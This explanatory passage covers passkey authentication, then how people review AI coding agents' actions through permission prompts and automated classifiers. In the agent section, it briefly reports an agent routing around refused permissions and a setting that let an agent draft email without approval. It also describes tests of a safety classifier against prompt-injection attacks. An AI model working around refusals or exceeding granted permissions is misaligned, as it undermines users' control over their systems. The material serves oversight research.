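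A person who lost a phone also lost any sign-in credentials stored only on it. In May 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft committed to letting people use their credentials on all their devices, including new ones, without registering each device at every website. The name "passkey" caught on at about the same time. Some sources, such as *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026), reserve it for credentials that synchronize between devices. Others, including the FIDO Alliance's surveys, also use it for credentials that stay on one device.

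### Registration and sign-in, step by step

Suppose Dana has an account at a bank whose address is harborbank.example. She registers a passkey as follows.

1. Dana signs in the old way and chooses "Create a passkey". The bank's site sends her browser a random number, called a challenge, and the address the passkey will belong to.
2. The browser checks that this address matches the site Dana is actually visiting.
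3. Her phone asks her to unlock it with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN.
4. The phone creates a new key pair for this account and stores the private key together with the bank's address.
5. The bank receives the public key and files it under Dana's account.

When she comes back the next day, she chooses to sign in with the passkey.

1. The bank sends a new challenge.
2. The browser reads the address of the page and looks only for passkeys that belong to it.
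3. Dana picks her passkey and unlocks the phone. The bank never receives her fingerprint or PIN.
4. The phone signs the challenge and the page's address with the private key.
5. The bank verifies the signature with the public key on file, and checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

In slightly simplified form, the phone computes

signature = Sign(private key, device data + Hash(challenge, page address)).

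The device data includes a scrambled form of the address the passkey belongs to and a record of whether the user unlocked the device. The standard recommends a challenge of at least 16 random bytes. Sixteen bytes allow about 3.4 × 10^38 values, so the bank will almost certainly never send the same challenge twice, and an attacker who records a signature can't reuse it to log in.

Dana only has to unlock her phone, which she already does many times a day. This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by applying a protection mechanism routinely and automatically.

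The bank also has to implement passkeys correctly, and Dana can't see whether it has. According to KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, researchers who studied 103 passkey deployments reported critical or high-severity flaws to 61 websites. Highly ranked sites were more susceptible than obscure ones. The firm attributes this to large sites having more ways to sign in, and so more places where a check can be missing. Users can't fix these flaws by changing what they do, but a site's engineers can test for them.

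### What happens to a phishing attempt

Mallory has now built a copy of the bank's sign-in page at harb0rbank.example, with a zero in place of the letter o, and she emails Dana the link. Dana probably won't notice the zero, just as most of Garfinkel's participants overlooked a misspelled address.

| Dana's way of signing in | What Mallory gets | What Dana has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A password she can use at the real bank at any time | The zero in the address |
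| Password and a texted code | Both, if she enters them at the real bank before the code expires | The zero in the address |
| Passkey | Nothing she can use | Nothing |

If Mallory's page requests a passkey for its own address, the phone has none. If it requests the passkey for harborbank.example, the browser rejects the request because the page is at a different address. Mallory could also start a sign-in at the real bank and relay its challenge to Dana, but this fails for the same reason. Even if the phone did sign, the signature would cover the wrong address and the bank would reject it.

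This is a stricter standard than the one Bonneau and colleagues used in 2012. They counted a scheme as resistant to phishing if an attacker could not collect credentials for later use, and excluded attacks that relay them immediately. A code that expires after a minute could meet their standard and still fail against Mallory.

Passkeys don't protect Dana from everything. Malware on her laptop may take over her session after she signs in, and a caller may persuade her to transfer money herself. If the bank still accepts Dana's old password, Mallory can also ask for that on her page instead of the passkey.

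### Key pairs without key management

People failed with PGP partly because they had to create, exchange and choose keys themselves. Passkeys use the same kind of key pair, but software handles those tasks. *SSH-Passkeys* (2025) reports an experiment comparing the two approaches in SSH, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Twenty people used SSH the traditional way, creating a key pair by hand and copying the public key to the remote computer, while another 20 used a new version that worked with passkeys.

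Eighteen of the 20 passkey users succeeded, compared with two of the 20 who managed their own keys, even though the second group looked for help outside the study. The passkey users also finished about four times as fast and were half as likely to have a wrong mental model of what they were doing.

With groups this small, the true success rates could be from about 68 to 99 percent with passkeys and from 1 to 32 percent without them. The ranges don't overlap, so the advantage is real for people like these. However, the researchers were testing their own design, and the task covered setup and first use but not replacing a lost phone or removing an intruder's key.

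### Copying passkeys between devices

A device-bound passkey never leaves the device that created it. A passkey provider, such as Apple's iCloud Keychain, Google Password Manager or an independent password manager, copies synced passkeys to the user's other devices.

Syncing saves a lot of work. If Ben keeps the passkeys for 60 accounts on one security key, he needs a spare in case he loses it, and he has to register the spare at all 60 websites. With synced passkeys, he signs in to his provider on a new phone and gets all 60 back. The table applies some of the 2012 definitions to both kinds of passkey.

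| Benefit | Password | Passkey on a security key | Synced passkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra to carry | Yes | No | Nearly, since he has his phone with him anyway |
| Works with existing websites unchanged | Yes | No | No |
| Easy recovery after a loss | Yes | Only with a spare key | Yes, if he can get back into his provider account |
| Resists phishing | No | Yes | Yes |
| A leak at one site can't open another | No, because people reuse passwords | Yes | Yes |
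| No third party to trust | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither kind keeps every benefit of passwords, so the 2012 finding still holds. The last row shows the main drawback of syncing. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) used the same framework and concluded that the security of synced passkeys depends mainly on the provider, which can become a single point of failure. If Mallory gets into Ben's provider account and passes its checks for adding a device, she gets the passkeys for all 60 accounts. With a device-bound passkey, she would have to steal the security key and get past its PIN.

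Most people who use passwords have a single point of failure too. Anyone who controls Ben's email account can use it to reset many of his passwords. A well-protected provider account may be safer than the email account, but it deserves more care than any other account he has.

### How many people use passkeys

Most figures on passkey adoption come from the FIDO Alliance, which exists to promote passkeys. The best figures describe what people did at large services. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025), published in October, uses data from nine member companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok. All nine had offered passkeys for one to three years. Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds* (2026) reports the results of the next edition, which covers 15 services.

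The FIDO Alliance also commissioned an online survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, conducted in April 2026, for *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026).

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Index, 2025 | Accounts that have a passkey | 36 percent |
| Index, 2025 | Sign-ins that use one | 26 percent |
| Index, 2026 | Active accounts that have a passkey | 38 percent |
| Index, 2026 | Successful sign-ins that use one | 36 percent |
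| Survey, 2026 | Adults who say they have enabled at least one | 75 percent |
| Survey, 2026 | Adults who say they use them whenever possible or most of the time | 49 percent |

The rise from 26 to 36 percent of sign-ins may be much smaller than it looks. The 2025 figure refers to all sign-ins and the 2026 figure to successful ones, and passkey attempts succeed more often. In 2025 they succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for other methods. If the earlier figure included failed attempts, the share of successful sign-ins that used a passkey was already

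(0.26 × 0.93) ÷ (0.26 × 0.93 + 0.74 × 0.63) = 34 percent.

In that case, the change of definition accounts for most of the increase. The group of services also changed between the two editions.

Data from Dashlane, a password manager company, also show growth. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reports that passkey sign-ins doubled but adoption is still slow. McConvey (2026), in *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability*, concludes from the same data that passkeys remain a secondary option. Switching to passkeys saves Dashlane's customers less effort than it saves most people, because software already fills in their passwords.

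In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated from public data and its own deployment records that 5 billion passkeys were in use. Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025) gives the Alliance's October 2025 estimate as about 3 billion. Both estimates count passkeys rather than people, so someone with passkeys for 20 accounts adds 20 to the total, even if they still type a password for most of them.

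The survey figures need the most caution. Shamas (2026), the Alliance's marketing chief, described the 49 percent as "nearly half the world's population", but the survey covered only adults in ten countries who regularly sign in to online services. Respondents may also have misunderstood the question. Some people confuse passkeys with fingerprint or face recognition, so someone who opens a banking app with a thumbprint may report using a passkey when the app has only stored a password.

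Enrollment also depends on how services ask users to create a passkey. Only 42 percent of eligible accounts in the 2026 Index had one. In *Moving Beyond Passwords*, Reittinger, Glas and Pernul (2026) ran a randomized trial with 3,680 users of a commercial healthcare platform. They found that nudges, small design changes that encourage a choice, significantly increased adoption if they appeared at the right point in a visit. Adoption figures therefore partly reflect how skillfully and persistently services prompt their users.

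Employers have moved to passkeys more slowly than their announcements imply. In the Alliance's survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organizations with at least 500 employees, 68 percent said they had deployed passkeys or were deploying or testing them. Only 30 percent said employees mostly signed in with a passkey, while 57 percent still relied mainly on a method open to phishing. Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, reports a survey by Yubico and Okta, which both sell sign-in products. In it, 87 percent of security professionals knew about passkeys but 43 percent still used passwords to sign in to work, so ignorance isn't the main obstacle.

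### Faster and more reliable than what?

In the 2025 Index, signing in took an average of 8.5 seconds with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with other methods, which included emailed links, texted codes and signing in through another company's account (FIDO Alliance, 2025). These other methods are slow partly because the user has to wait for a message and switch to another app. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how passkeys compare with a browser that fills in a saved password in a few seconds.

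If Dana spends a minute creating a passkey and saves 22.7 seconds each time she uses it, she has saved more time than she spent by the third sign-in. If her password manager already signs her in within eight seconds, she never recovers that minute. The passkey would still protect her against phishing, but she wouldn't notice that benefit on an ordinary day.

The 2026 Index reports that passkeys were 2.8 times as fast as the alternatives and saved 27 seconds on average. If both numbers describe the same services, passkey sign-ins took about 15 seconds and the others about 42. That passkey time is longer than the previous year's, probably because the services or their ways of timing a sign-in differed, not because passkeys became slower. Neither edition therefore gives a reliable speed for passkeys in general.

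Passkeys' advantage in success rate also halved, to 15 points, because passkeys succeeded 93 percent of the time in both editions while the rate for other methods rose from 63 to 78 percent. Part of the remaining gap may come from who uses each method. Someone signing in on a familiar phone is likely to use a passkey and likely to succeed, while someone on a borrowed computer with a half-remembered password is likely to fail. A service could separate the effect of the method from the effect of who uses it by randomly choosing which method to offer first to people who have both.

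Even so, many ordinary people now complete this step quickly, usually on the first attempt. The independent evidence on how well they manage their passkeys is less favorable.

### Where is the passkey?

The website stores a passkey's public key, and the user's device or provider stores the private key. Ana can therefore delete her passkey from her phone and still see it listed in her account at the website, or delete it at the website and find that her phone keeps offering a passkey that no longer works. If she pictures a passkey as one thing in one place, that picture will mislead her, much as the wastebasket on the screen does.

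This matters most after a break-in. Anyone who gets into Ana's account once, perhaps a former partner who knows her password, can register their own passkey and keep using it. In *Maybe there's only one passkey?* (Daffalla, Myers and colleagues, 2026), 31 people tried to help the victim of such an attack, using real Google, PayPal and LinkedIn accounts that the researchers had set up. They had to do three things to make an account safe.

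| Action | Attacker's copy of the password | Attacker's passkey | Attacker's open session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the password | Stops working | Still works | May stay open |
| Delete his passkey at the website | Still works | Stops working | May stay open |
| End all sessions | Still works | Still works | Closed |

No participant removed all three kinds of access without help. Many did not find the attacker's passkey until a researcher prompted them, and some assumed that a new password would disable it. As with the common access list in Multics, removing one kind of access left others in place, and here each kind has its own controls.

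The services made the task harder. Google's Security Checkup, a guided review of an account, did not cover passkeys, so people who finished it believed they were safe. Google also gave nearly identical labels to different passkeys from the same provider. LinkedIn sent no email when someone added a passkey. PayPal and LinkedIn told users who deleted a passkey to remove it from its device as well, which is impossible when the device belongs to the attacker. Because of this message, a few participants who had secured the account thought they had failed. Others deleted everything, including the victim's own passkeys.

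The participants weren't a random sample, but they should have done better than most people. All had a university degree, 14 considered themselves highly skilled, and seven worked at a clinic that helps victims of technological abuse. All had also just practiced creating and using a passkey. If 31 people like these all fail, the true success rate is unlikely to be above about 9 percent. But the study tested a rare emergency, and it does not show that passkeys make break-ins more common. The services could also fix many of the problems it found, for example with clearer labels and a review that lists every way into the account.

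Differences among websites add to the confusion. Ramat, Kartchner and Seamons examined how people find, set up, use and remove passkeys on 111 websites between January and May 2025. They found that several sites shared the same problematic designs and that the experience varied significantly from site to site. A user who learns to remove a passkey on one site may therefore have to learn again on the next.

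### Lost phones, shared accounts and new providers

If Ben loses his only phone, he can recover his synced passkeys only if he can still sign in to the account that syncs them. If he didn't sync them and has no spare passkey on another device, he depends on each website's recovery procedure, such as an emailed link. An attacker can use that procedure too. If Ben's bank lets anyone who controls his email account replace his passkey, an attacker who gets into his email can also get into his bank account.

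In the Alliance's survey, 89 percent of employers were confident that they could restore an employee's access, though only 38 percent were very confident. Those who were confident relied on these methods, and could name more than one.

| Method | Share of confident organizations |
|---|---|
| Secure recovery by an administrator | 51 percent |
| Recovery through the platform or cloud | 42 percent |
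| More than one credential or device per employee | 41 percent |
| A manager or colleague vouches for the employee | 40 percent |
| An outside company verifies identity | 30 percent |

The survey measured decision-makers' confidence, not how often recovery succeeded or impostors were turned away. An administrator or colleague who restores access for a panicked caller can be fooled by an impostor, just as a help desk can when it resets a password. A second passkey on a separate device avoids this risk because no one has to decide whether the caller is genuine, but the employee must have registered it before losing the first.

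Passkeys can make accounts harder to share. A couple can share a password for an electricity account by saying it aloud. With passkeys, they need a provider that lets them share one, or a website that lets each of them register their own. On a shared computer, passkeys can be too easy to share, because anyone who can unlock the device may be able to use them. A partner who knows Ana's PIN, for example, may be able to sign in to her accounts. Among organizations that reported technical barriers, 39 percent named shared devices, such as kiosks and frontline workers' terminals.

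Ben may also want to leave his provider. He can write a password on paper and type it in anywhere, but he can't do that with a private key, so the old and new providers have to cooperate. Waichulis writes that Apple added export support before Google, but that moving passkeys still has to become seamless. People with many passkeys may find it too much trouble to change phones or password managers if export is difficult, but easy export might let a thief who unlocks the phone take the passkeys. Among employers reporting technical barriers, 39 percent also worried about the export of synced passkeys.

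### Why a better method can still be a burden

Stajano, one of the four researchers behind the 2012 comparison, had designed one of the schemes in it, Pico. He proposed it in 2011 as a small device that would store a different key pair for each of its owner's accounts and sign the owner in when they were nearby. Audiences liked the idea. He and his team built prototypes, gave them to people to use in daily life, and interviewed them afterwards. In one trial, users of the image-sharing service Gyazo could sign in with Pico. In another, a browser add-on made ordinary websites behave as if they supported Pico.

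Pico's users were unenthusiastic, even though they had complained about passwords. Stajano writes that those who rejected it "were just being pragmatic", and gives two main reasons. First, people had already found ways to cope with passwords, such as keeping a notebook, reusing passwords, letting the browser remember them or clicking "forgot password" every time. They compared Pico with these habits, not with the rules they were supposed to follow. Second, Pico worked with only a few of their accounts, so they had to learn a new habit and keep their old ones for the rest. Stajano relates this to the compliance budget, since Pico added a demand without removing the old one.

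His account is a look back at a single project by its inventor, and he admits the prototypes were clunky. The trials can't show how many people would have accepted a polished Pico that worked with a few accounts, or a clunky one that worked with all of them. But his explanation fits the slow growth in passkey use. Suppose Dana has 50 accounts and ten of them accept passkeys. She still needs a notebook or a password manager for the other 40, so she might as well keep her passwords for the first ten there too.

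Passkeys have an advantage over Pico because Apple, Google and Microsoft could build support for them into devices and browsers that people already used. If Dana's ten accounts are the ones she uses every day, passkeys can save her time long before she can stop using passwords. The Alliance acknowledges that the change is incomplete, and Shamas calls the step from rollout to habitual use "a work in progress".

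### The password that remains

Most websites that offer passkeys also keep the password as a fallback. This helps people who have lost their device or are using a borrowed one, but it also leaves accounts open to phishing, which passkeys were meant to prevent. If a company's 1,000 employees use passkeys for 95 percent of their sign-ins but every account still accepts a password, an attacker can phish all 1,000 of them.

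Mallory's fake bank page could say that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for a password. Many people might enter one, as nearly all the bank customers did when Schechter and colleagues replaced their personal picture with a maintenance notice. Passkey users might be more suspicious, because they would have to do something unusual, whereas the bank customers only had to overlook a missing picture. They might also be unable to reveal their password because they have forgotten it.

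Some evidence suggests that passkeys help even while passwords remain. In the 2026 Index, all eight services that measured phishing reported fewer successful attacks after introducing passkeys, and three reported fewer account takeovers. These are before-and-after reports from companies that had chosen to adopt passkeys, and other defences may have improved over the same period. Among employers that had begun a rollout, only 32 percent reported fewer phishing incidents, although some of the others may have had few to begin with or may not have counted them.

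Nine of the 13 services that answered a question in the 2026 Index planned to offer accounts without passwords within a year. Diego Zavala, who presented the results for the Alliance, advised services to make passkeys the default and remove weak fallbacks. Waichulis expects passwords to survive until websites delete the password field. But once a site deletes it, a customer who loses his devices can get back in only through the recovery procedure. If that procedure is a link sent to an email account protected by a password, Mallory will email the customer her fake page and ask for that password instead.

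## How well people review the actions of AI agents

Passkeys spare people from judging whether a sign-in page is genuine, but people who use AI agents now have to judge the agents' actions, sometimes hundreds of times a day. An AI agent is an AI system that can act, for example by running commands or changing files, as well as produce text. The best evidence on how people supervise agents concerns coding agents, which write and test software on a developer's computer.

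Suppose Ben asks a coding agent to fix how his website displays dates. The agent reads the relevant files, but before running a command, it shows Ben the command and asks for his approval. He can approve it, reject it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. He approves it. The agent then asks to change a file, then to run a test, then to download a missing component, and Ben has answered a dozen prompts before the dates are right.

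An early Android app could ask only for permissions from a fixed list, while a coding agent can propose any command the computer will accept. The text of a command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in setup.py.

### How common the prompts are

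*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which 31 percent of developers reported using AI agents in 2025 and 59 percent did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen paused to let the user approve or refuse an action, 16 let users set limits in advance, such as which folders the agent may open, and 14 accepted written rules. The table gives the main choices designers make about permission prompts. A sandbox is a closed-off area that limits what a program can reach.

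| Design choice | Common in products | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent asks | Before every command, or when an action would reach outside the sandbox | Only when the estimated risk is high |
| Answers on offer | Allow, refuse, always allow | Edit the command first, or refuse with a comment |
| What the user sees | The text of the command | An explanation of the risk, or a summary of the whole plan |

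Clicking "Always allow" saves the user from later prompts, but each click also lets the agent do more without asking. Wang and colleagues found few systems that show users how much these permissions have grown.

They worked from public documentation, so they may have missed some features. They also compare agent prompts to browser warnings and write that users click through more than 90 percent of certificate warnings without reading them. But the work they cite is about analysts who handle security alarms at companies. Akhawe and Felt measured lower click-through rates in Firefox and Chrome, and their data did not show whether users had read the warnings.

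Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four asked the user for decisions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

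Some of the settings did not work as a user would expect. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for email, but Claude still created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic, which makes Claude. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, a new session started without the permissions users had granted earlier, but a reopened session kept them. A user who thinks starting a new session withdraws access is in much the same position as the Multics user who deleted a line from the common access list.

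### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic then changed the default on several plans to an AI classifier that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the Claude Code change, including evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

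A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the automated check blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers blocked six that the check had allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

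| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The tester and the automated check would together have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, if either could block a command alone. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised detection by about half a percentage point.

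Testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their hit rate of 13.6 percent, they would have blocked about 16 if what they noticed had been unrelated to what the check noticed. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so the testers probably tended to miss the same commands as the check, which would make them less useful as second reviewers. Some commands may have been harder for both to recognize.

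The calculation applies to a person who must answer every prompt. The experiment did not test someone who sees only a few requests a week because a check has already removed the routine ones.

### Did attention fall during the session?

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like habituation, which earlier studies of browser warnings also found. The automated check did equally well at any point in the session.

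But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Suppose half the testers are careful and half are hasty, and that throughout the session the careful ones block 29 percent of dangerous commands and the hasty ones block 5 percent. An early group with equal numbers of both would block 17 percent. If only hasty testers get through 50 prompts before the dangerous one appears, the late group would block 5 percent. These figures would match Anthropic's even though nobody had become less attentive.

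Placing the dangerous prompt at random would have made the groups more alike, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor did this. Even with random placement, people who gave up early would be missing from the late group. Habituation is still the more plausible explanation because other experiments have consistently found it, but these figures do not measure its size.

### How far the study can be trusted

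Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its product. About a month earlier, according to Willison, an employee had said publicly that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeated the figures without independently checking them. A slight bias can't explain the difference between 13.6 and 89 percent, but the experiment's design could have affected both numbers.

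The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so, like the people who played a doctor in the banking experiment, they may have taken less care than they would at home. They may also have reasoned that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners about permission requests, 82 percent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than a developer working alone. The experiment is good evidence that paid testers in such sessions rarely stop a dangerous command, but it doesn't show exactly how often developers working on their own code would stop one.

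The check's 89 percent score is less certain than the large number of testers suggests, because Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If it used only ten and showed each to about 105 people, a check that missed one command would score 90 percent, but that score would not reliably predict how it would do on another ten.

The experiment also gives only hit rates, not false alarm rates. Anthropic reports that at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, the check had blocked something at least once in about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May. Most sessions there therefore ran without a block, but this does not show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

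All the test commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so it did not test requests whose danger depends on what the user wants. For example, deleting a database is correct if Ben asked the agent to remove it, but a disaster if he asked for a new date format. Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved in the decision because only they know their own intentions, which they often leave out of their instructions. They also warn that an attacker who can mislead one AI model may be able to mislead the model that supervises it. Anthropic's experiment did not test attempts to fool the check either, so it does not contradict either argument.

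### Evidence beyond the experiment

Anthropic also examined real use. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check.

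Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. If each mode had ten seriously harmful sessions, but the system flagged 160 manual sessions and 417 automated ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent with no difference in harm.

Two outside firms tested the automated check, but neither compared it with human reviewers. Apollo Research used invented attacks to find the check's weaknesses, and the check still missed 7 percent of these attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none succeeded. This second result is weak evidence that the check works, because such attacks had succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time against Anthropic's latest models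 without it.

As of November 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the 1,053-tester experiment. The closest test is an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarize. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions by approving each one, leaving the decisions to an AI model, or writing rules in advance. The written rules stopped less overreach than either of the other methods. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far, partly because participants who could set a rule usually chose "ask" and so had to decide later anyway. This supports Anthropic's general point that human approval is weak protection, but it does not confirm the 13.6 percent figure.

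*Are You Sure?* (2026) studied how vulnerable 303 people were to agents that misled them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared four approval screen designs in an experiment with 80 volunteers.

### What 97 percent approval means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the company's figure was 97 percent. Anthropic called the problem approval fatigue, a form of warning fatigue in people who must approve a long series of an agent's actions.

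A high approval rate alone is not evidence of fatigue. Like the click-through rate for certificate warnings, it mostly measures how people respond to harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of its prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could have happened because users became careless, because the agent began to propose better commands, or because different people were using it.

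Claude Code's users refuse about 3 percent of all prompts, for whatever reason. In the experiment, testers refused 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, so the danger did influence them. Those who had seen 50 or more prompts refused about 5 percent of the dangerous commands, which is not far above the users' rate for all prompts. The two groups are different people, but the comparison suggests that after 50 prompts, the content of a command had little effect on whether testers approved it.

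Many users had also turned off prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and 62 percent of users had at some time either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). About half had written a rule that approved some of these commands automatically. Such rules can approve more than users expect. If Ben tires of approving test runs and lets the agent run any Python program, the agent can also run one that deletes his photographs, without asking him first.

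*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review had played a part in 105. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved a prompt that did not make clear what the command would do to the files (some reports fall in both groups). The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, which may be right. The reports cannot show how often automatic approval causes problems, because people do not report the times when nothing goes wrong.

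### Rejecting a plan and catching a danger

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more than individual commands. That is probably right, because users see a plan while they are thinking about the task, and it describes the work in terms they already use, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for protection mechanisms.

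But people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety. Ben may turn one down because he wants to keep his old calendar or the agent has misunderstood which page he meant. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or changed more than asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent named a risky or destructive command.

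A good plan can still lead to a dangerous command. A user might read "delete the old test data" carefully and approve it, and the agent might then run a command that names the wrong folder. To compare people's attention to plans and to commands, a researcher would have to put equally serious dangers in both and count how many people noticed each one.

### How developers say they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle requests.

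| What they said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 48 percent |
| I skim them | 34 percent |
| I check which file the request names | 32 percent |
| I focus on the command or title | 25 percent |
| I approve by default | 21 percent |
| I have become less careful over time | 34 percent |

The researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. The answers are also self-reported. Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, while Anthropic's testers let 86 percent of dangerous commands through. Both results can be true, since the people were different and someone can read a command without recognizing the danger. But people also tend to overstate their vigilance, as the answers to Felt's Android survey suggested.

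In the interviews, developers explained why their attention declined. One said stopping to approve things defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring when the requests all began to look alike. A third said he almost gave up on review when he had three hours to deliver something.

Herley's arithmetic partly supports these developers. If Ben gets 100 prompts a day and needs ten seconds to read each one properly, he spends about 17 minutes a day, or 61 hours over 220 working days. Reading them properly is worthwhile for him only if it saves him more than 61 hours of repairs a year. On a personal project with good backups, it probably does not. On a company's live database, a single bad command could take far more than 61 hours to repair, and much of the harm would fall on other people.

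Developers look closely only at some requests. In the survey, 77 percent said they took more care when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent when a request was unexpected. Sixty-two percent would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56 percent would never give it full control of the machine. Checking some requests more closely than others is a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if the danger is visible in the request. Ben can't tell from "python3 setup.py" that the script deletes files.

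Refusing a permission request may not prevent the refused action either. One interviewee turned down several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and noticed that it stopped asking but kept working. He could not tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. Most users want an agent to find a harmless alternative, but the permission prompt serves no purpose if the agent reaches the forbidden result with another command.

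### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Most lived in the United States, and half used coding agents every day. The researchers asked about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading passwords and other secrets, running destructive commands, or connecting to the internet, and how often the developers approved each kind without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one kind this way. The share was lowest for secrets and other sensitive files, at 21 percent, and highest for access to the internet and outside services, at 36 percent.

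| Group | Often approved at least one kind of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 64 of 105 (61 percent) |
| Reviewed less of it carefully | 65 of 97 (67 percent) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice | 103 of 147 (70 percent) |
| Knew of none | 20 of 46 (43 percent) |

The small difference between the first two groups could easily be chance. A developer who reads every line the agent writes may therefore still approve its commands without checking them carefully, though a sample of this size could miss a moderate difference. Developers can reread finished code, but to approve a command they must predict its effects, which may leave no trace in the code. Only 20 percent of the developers kept or checked a log of what their agents had done.

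Developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines an agent has changed, were a partial exception. They less often approved four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without close review. This may be because a diff gives people something concrete to look at, or because careful people are more likely to open one.

People who knew of incidents were less careful in their approvals, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing of incidents may not be the cause. People who give agents more dangerous work may hear about more incidents and also face more approval prompts, which the survey did not count. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that telling developers about the risks is enough to make them review requests closely.

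Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or stop an operation, reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. This seems to conflict with Salerno's survey, in which 70 percent said they oversaw agents more closely when the work was important or risky. People may take more care with their own riskiest tasks and still approve more requests without close review than people whose work is less risky. They may also describe the rule they believe in when asked how they decide, but give answers closer to their actual habits when asked how often they do something.

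Wu's figures also depend on respondents' memory and honesty. The researchers discarded most of the responses collected through social media, largely because people had finished suspiciously fast, and may have lost some genuine answers. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can also be reasonable. The survey measured this habit, and no one checked how many of the approvals were mistakes.

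Wu and colleagues list four hypotheses for others to test, which their own survey does not establish:

- Showing what an action will change leads people to review it more closely and decide better, instead of only feeling more confident.
- Developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it when necessary pay less attention to its permission requests.
- People review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.
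- Demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they do not fully understand, rather than the other way round.

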